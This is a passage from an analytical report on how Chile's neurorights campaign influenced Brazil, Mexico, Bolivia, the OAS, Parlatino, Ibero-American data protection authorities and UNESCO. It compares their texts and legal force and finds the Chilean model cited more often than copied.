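The southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul changed its constitution in late 2023 or early 2024. Yuste told Spanish senators that the state had followed Chile's example. He said that people there had brought him over to speak to the government and the state parliament, and that 16 parties had unanimously supported an amendment. He gave no date for the visit, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the result.

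Accounts of the amendment's text differ. Sánchez, Colombara and Monti (2024) write in *En defensa de los neuroderechos* that it makes the safeguarding of mental integrity a constitutional principle. Their book, a collection of essays on Girardi's case against Emotiv, comes from the Kamanau Foundation, a Chilean organisation that works on neurorights law and litigation in Latin America. Yuste described a more demanding amendment, which protected brain activity and information drawn from it, as in Chile, and also required companies that use neurotechnology to be transparent.

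Even on Yuste's reading, the amendment would have limited reach. It binds the state's institutions, but since 2022 Brazil's constitution has allowed only the federal government to legislate on personal data protection. Rio Grande do Sul can apply the principle to its research policy or public hospitals much more easily than it can regulate a foreign company that sells headsets online. Comprehensive rules for such companies would have to come from the federal congress, where PEC 29 is stalled.

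### Mexico

Mexico has had constitutional proposals and a charter. Sánchez and colleagues report that legislators introduced proposals for constitutional reform in 2023. In an interview published in March 2024, Yuste told Rodrigues that Mexico had a proposal similar to the one Chile had approved. Pintarelli, also referring to a proposal, cited Mexico as a country moving in the same direction. No neurorights amendment appears to have followed by 2026.

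The charter, whose title translates as the Charter of Rights of the Person in the Digital Environment, won approval and includes a chapter on neurorights. It appears to come from the National Transparency System, which brought together Mexico's federal and state information authorities. It serves as a guide to good practice and does not create new rights that people can enforce in court. Its institutional backing has weakened because Mexico abolished the federal information and data protection institute at the centre of that system in 2025.

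Data protection specialists seem to have been the main channel between Mexico and the Chilean campaign. The Kamanau book includes an essay comparing digital rights and neurorights in Mexico and Chile, written by Arístides Guerrero García, who led Mexico City's information and data protection authority. The campaign also had a parliamentary contact in Gabriela Cuevas, a Mexican deputy listed with Girardi and Yuste in 2020. These connections make Chilean influence plausible, but the evidence is stronger for Brazil, where a drafter named Law 21.383 as the example to follow.

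### The forum in Tarija, Bolivia

The campaign reached Bolivia through "Diálogos con el Futuro", a forum held in the southern city of Tarija around the middle of 2024. It followed the example of Congreso Futuro, according to Aliaga in *Rafael Yuste advierte sobre la manipulación cerebral en el mundo*. Yuste gave the main talk, and Girardi took part with two other Chilean politicians. The sponsors included local universities, the United Nations Development Programme and the Fundación para el Periodismo, the journalism foundation that published Aliaga's article.

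Yuste explained the five rights and told the audience what Chile and Rio Grande do Sul had done. He urged Bolivian citizens, scientists and politicians to debate neurorights nationally, regionally and locally, and not to exclude themselves from the solution. Much of his other advice was about education. He wanted Bolivia to invest in digital skills so that young people could take part in technological change.

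Aliaga mentions no bill, and Girardi told Marca Chile only that "we visited Bolivia" while exporting the forum. For the forum to lead to legislation, a Bolivian legislator would need to take up the idea, as Girardi did in Chile.

### How far Chile has been a model

In 2024, Colorado and California passed binding laws that added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their existing consumer privacy statutes, rather than creating a new constitutional right. Yuste's foundation supported both laws.

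| Text | What it covers | Legal force | Connection with Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's charter, 2021 | Identity, decisions, brain data, bias and enhancement | Not binding | Developed in parallel; both drew on Yuste |
| Cantabria's bill, 2025 | Neural data | Not passed by mid-October 2026 | No clear link |
| Brazil's PEC 29, 2023 | Mental integrity and algorithmic transparency | Awaiting a rapporteur in August 2026 | A drafter cites Law 21.383 |
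| Rio Grande do Sul's amendment | Mental integrity | Binding within the state's powers | Yuste says it followed Chile |
| Mexico's proposals, 2023 | Neurorights in the constitution | Apparently not adopted | Yuste calls one similar to Chile's |
| Mexico's charter | A chapter on neurorights | Not binding | Professional contacts |
| Colorado and California, 2024 | Neural data in consumer privacy law | Binding | Same campaign, different legal route |

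Girardi's claim is fair if "model" means an example that campaigners and legislators cite, as Pintarelli did in Brazil and Yuste did in Madrid and Tarija. It is overstated if it means that countries around the world have adopted Chile's legislation. None of the four countries has put a comparable clause in its national constitution. In March 2024, more than two years after the amendment, Yuste himself told Rodrigues that Chile was still the only country whose population had effective protection.

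Girardi's food-labelling law is a useful comparison because other countries, including Peru, Mexico and Israel, have since adopted similar mandatory warning labels. The law gave other governments a working system to copy. Chile's neurorights amendment offers them much less while the neuroprotection bill is unfinished. Colorado and California have added definitions of neural data to privacy laws already in operation, and Yuste recommended those examples when a Spanish senator asked him what to do.

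## Adoption by Inter-American and other international bodies

The campaign has advanced more easily in international bodies, where Girardi had hoped to take it in 2020, than in most national parliaments. Experts draft a text, and an official body adopts it as soft law, meaning declarations, principles or model laws that guide states without binding them. Governments therefore have little reason to resist, and legislators and judges can cite the text once it is adopted.

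The Inter-American Juridical Committee, a group of eleven jurists, advises the Organization of American States (OAS) on international law. It took up neurotechnology in April 2021 and adopted a declaration that August, two months before Law 21.383 came into force. The regional campaign therefore ran alongside the Chilean one.

Ramiro Orias, the Bolivian lawyer who was the committee's rapporteur on the subject, calls the declaration the first statement on neurotechnology by an official OAS body (*Los neuroderechos. Una nueva frontera para los derechos humanos*, 2022). The declaration identified problems but did not list rights. The committee was concerned about loss of autonomy, health and integrity, mental privacy, unequal access and discrimination. It was also concerned about freedom of expression and access to public information, which Yuste's list does not cover. It wanted users and regulators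 to be able to understand how the devices work, and feared that exaggerated news about neurotechnology, whether hopeful or alarming, would hinder informed debate. Girardi's remarks about Neuralink in Chile's Senate were an exaggeration of this kind.

### The expert group and the Kamanau Foundation

Nine outside experts advised the committee, including Yuste and Moisés Sánchez, whom GECTI (2024), an internet law group at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, lists as executive director of the Kamanau Foundation. The experts also included Eduardo Bertoni, who had run Argentina's data protection agency, and Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, a former Spanish justice minister who had worked on Spain's Charter of Digital Rights.

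Ciro Colombara, who had advised Chile's senators on the amendment, also joined the OAS experts and later co-edited Kamanau's book on the Emotiv case. Sánchez and colleagues trace the regional work to 2019, when they began working with Yuste. According to Orias, Kamanau's support was fundamental to the committee's early discussions, and the foundation helped arrange the experts' regular meetings.

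The committee gained specialist knowledge this way, but its texts do not independently confirm the campaign's ideas. Sánchez and colleagues cite the OAS principles as evidence that Latin America leads the world in protecting neurorights, but two of the book's three editors had advised on those principles.

Orias recalls that one of the committee's first discussions was about whether a new set of rights was emerging, as some of the experts advising it thought. The committee chose instead to work from existing rights and explain how they apply to neurotechnology.

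Girardi was not in the expert group, and his contribution here seems to have been indirect, through the Chilean precedent. *Informe de avance* (Orias Arredondo, 2022), a draft of the principles, mentioned recent legislative initiatives in Chile and Brazil in its preamble, but the final preamble omits them.

### The ten Inter-American principles

On 9 March 2023, the ten members of the Comité Jurídico Interamericano present in Rio de Janeiro unanimously adopted its *Declaración de Principios Interamericanos en Materia de Neurociencias, Neurotecnologías y Derechos Humanos* (2023). It has ten principles, down from fifteen in the draft of April 2022.

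The final wording is also softer. The draft included a requirement that states prohibit malicious neurotechnologies, and the heading of that principle mentioned moratoria. The final version omits both and in several places replaces "must" with "shall seek to". Where the committee's notes describe the principles as non-binding, they refer to comments the United States had submitted a week earlier, so American objections may explain some of the change. Ecuador and Panama also sent comments. Ecuador's additions included references to Indigenous peoples and people of African descent, and Panama's included stronger safeguards for people who cannot consent.

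The principles protect mental privacy in the most detail. They classify neural data as highly sensitive and require consent that is free, informed, express and specific. People may withdraw consent at any time and, according to the notes, should have a simple, free way to have their data deleted. Girardi later obtained something close to this from Emotiv through the courts. The notes also count fMRI as a neurotechnology, avoiding the gap Pedro Maldonado had found in Chile's neuroprotection bill.

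In the notes, the committee accepts that current devices cannot "read the mind", a more careful position than Girardi took in the Senate. But it also calls brain activity the most reliable form of biometric identification, which is doubtful because a person's EEG signals vary from one recording session to the next.

The committee differs most from Yuste on enhancement. He wants a right to fair access to it, whereas under the committee's principles states should guarantee fair access to neurotechnology in general but limit and supervise enhancement. The heading of the sixth principle even refers to "exclusive" therapeutic use, although its text allows states to regulate other uses. According to the notes, a complete ban might drive enhancement underground.

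The ten principles also omit the term "free will". The committee refers instead to self-determination and freedom of thought, which courts already know how to apply, and so avoids Ienca's objection to free will as a legal right. None of the principles contains the word "neurorights".

The principles go further on enforcement than Yuste's list. They call for an independent national authority to supervise neurotechnology and for access to courts and compensation. They also prohibit coercive treatment and the use of neurotechnology for torture. According to the notes, prosecutors, courts, police and prisons should neither order nor promote its use. This would rule out the compulsory scan that Abel Wajnerman raised as a possibility during the debate on Chile's bill.

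### Parlatino's model law

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) brings together members of national congresses but cannot legislate for their countries. In June 2022 it approved the *Declaración con recomendaciones sobre la necesidad de introducción de los neuro derechos*, urging those congresses to put neurorights into their constitutions and ordinary legislation.

The declaration lists eight neurorights. Four match Ienca and Andorno's list, two match Yuste's (fair access to enhancement and protection from bias), and the other two are autonomy of the will and personal self-determination. Chile's influence is clearer in the recommendations that legislation set the "conditions and restrictions" on using technology on people and give special protection to the integrity of the brain and mind. Chile's Law 21.383 has a very similar structure.

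Parlatino's committee on education, culture, science, technology and communication then worked on a model law, as Parlatino's *Guía para la elaboración de la Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos* (2022) records. The resulting *Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos para América Latina y el Caribe* (2023) is the regional text closest to Yuste's proposal. Its fifth article includes all five of his rights.

| Yuste's right | Inter-American principles | Parlatino model law |
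|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Neural data are highly sensitive and require express consent | Included |
| Personal identity | People keep control over their own identity | Included, with personal autonomy |
| Free will | Not named; self-determination and freedom of thought instead | Included, with self-determination |
| Fair access to mental augmentation | Fair access to neurotechnology, but strict limits on augmentation | Included |
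| Protection from bias | A general rule against discrimination, which the notes extend to algorithms | Included, with automated decisions |

Girardi's influence is also easiest to see here. The preamble names studies by Chile's Senate as one of the main sources, and the notes to the list of rights cite a book by his Future Committee and a December 2021 Parlatino seminar that the Chilean Senate's television channel broadcast.

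Parlatino's article on rights also quotes José Manuel Muñoz and José Ángel Marinaro, who argue that neurorights will succeed only if lawyers can reinterpret existing guarantees. Sánchez and colleagues report that both men later submitted expert opinions to Chile's Supreme Court in Girardi's case. Parlatino thus took its list of rights largely from Yuste but quoted an argument closer to that of his critics.

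The model law adds two very broad rights of its own. One prohibits any intervention in a person's neural connections without that person's consent, even in medicine, and makes no exception for an unconscious patient who needs emergency treatment. The other protects people from any uninformed interference with their thinking, including hypnosis and "suggestion", so read literally it could cover ordinary advertising.

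Another clause requires both a court order and the person's consent for techniques that reveal mental activity. It follows two clauses on criminal procedure, so it was probably meant for suspects and prisoners. But it refers to treatments and is not limited to criminal cases, so a hospital might also need a judge's permission for a brain scan.

Some of these problems would matter less if national legislators rewrote the text, as Parlatino expects them to. According to the preamble, the law is deliberately general so that countries can adapt it. Each country would choose its own supervisory authority and penalties, for example. A country that adopted the law would have to give people a fast legal action against violations, similar to the one Girardi used in Chile. In a later declaration, Parlatino (2025) called the model law "un avance sin igual" (an unequalled advance), but no country appears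 to have enacted it.

### Ibero-American data protection authorities

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos) links privacy regulators in Latin America, Spain and Portugal. At its twentieth-anniversary meeting in La Antigua, Guatemala, on 25 September 2023, the members present endorsed the 2021 declaration and the 2023 principles. The network also set up a working group on neural data (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos, 2023).

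This endorsement could have more practical effect than one by another group of legislators. Many of the network's members already enforce privacy laws and can apply the stricter rules for sensitive data to brain recordings without a new statute. The network's declaration classifies all neural data as sensitive because they are both health data and biometric data that can identify a person, and it treats their processing as high-risk.

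The reasoning about biometrics is open to challenge because the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when they are processed to identify a person. A headset company that knows its customers from their accounts doesn't need to identify them from brain signals. The argument from health is stronger, but a company could still dispute whether a reading of concentration during a video game reveals anything about health. Colorado and California avoided this uncertainty by naming neural data in their statutes.

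ElHuffPost's *Los expertos en privacidad coinciden* (June 2026) reported that Ibero-American data protection authorities had agreed on a document calling for limits on neurotechnology. The experts expected "dream hacking" and "brain espionage" to become possible fairly soon. Several authorities proposed prohibiting certain uses, including the creation of "digital twins" of dead people. Banning such twins would probably require new legislation in some countries, because privacy law often protects only the living. The GDPR, for example, does not apply to the dead, although member states may make their own rules.

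### UNESCO and the United Nations

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025. UNESCO asks states to apply existing human rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, to neurotechnology, and the text creates no new ones. UNESCO also advises against non-therapeutic use on children and warns about employers who monitor their workers' brains. The Recommendation also covers non-neural data, such as eye movements, from which software can infer a person's mental state.

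According to Orias, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had already asked in December 2021 whether neurotechnology required a new set of rights or whether existing rights covered the dangers. As candidates, the committee named Ienca and Andorno's four rights rather than Yuste's five.

The neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the legal scholar Nita Farahany, not Yuste, co-chaired the expert group that prepared the recommendation. Chile seems to have mattered mostly as an example. *‘What seemed like science fiction is already here’* (2023) reports that Gabriela Ramos, then head of social and human sciences at UNESCO, acknowledged in July 2023 that the Chilean model worked. UNESCO had also published an article presenting Chile as a pioneer, and Parlatino used that article as a source for its model law.

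The recommendation does not require states to carry it out, but it does impose procedural duties that the Inter-American principles lack. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year of the conference that adopted it. They must also report on what they have done.

The UN's Human Rights Council has moved more cautiously. A draft resolution for its autumn 2022 session stated that the effects of neurotechnology on human rights were not fully understood and assigned the council's advisory committee to study them. The committee completed its report, *Efectos, oportunidades y retos de la neurotecnología* (Comité Asesor del Consejo de Derechos Humanos, 2024), in August 2024.

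### Use by legislators and courts

Nobody can sue a company simply for breaching one of these texts, and a state can ignore them without breaking the law. They are useful mainly for interpreting binding treaties such as the American Convention on Human Rights, which already protects private life and guarantees an effective remedy. The Inter-American principles explain how those guarantees apply to brain data, and a court could adopt that reasoning.

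Yuste's foundation has supported this approach. In a legal analysis, the Neurorights Foundation (2022) described existing international frameworks for neurotechnology as "exclusively soft law" and found gaps in them. It recommended further interpretation of current treaties, a code of conduct for states and companies, and more soft law.

So far, other international bodies have made the most visible use of these texts. The OAS committee cited Parlatino's 2022 declaration, and the data protection network then endorsed the OAS principles. These citations make the consensus look broader but give no additional protection to people who buy headsets.

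No court appears to have based a decision on the Inter-American principles or the Parlatino model law. Chile's Supreme Court decided *Girardi v. Emotiv* five months after the OAS committee adopted the principles, but it based its order mainly on Chilean law.

Colombia offers the best sign of influence on a legislature. Senado de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate en Senado al Proyecto de Ley* (2025) shows that a bill to regulate "principles on neurosciences, neurotechnologies, human rights" was before the Senate in April 2025. The bill's title is almost the same as that of the Inter-American declaration, so its drafters very probably used the OAS text. Sánchez had spoken about regional regulation at GECTI's conference in Bogotá a year earlier, though nothing shows that his talk led to the bill. In August 2025 the Senate published a report on a bill with the same title and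 a new number, apparently a second attempt. An ordinary bill in Colombia must pass four debates, and this one had not yet had its first.
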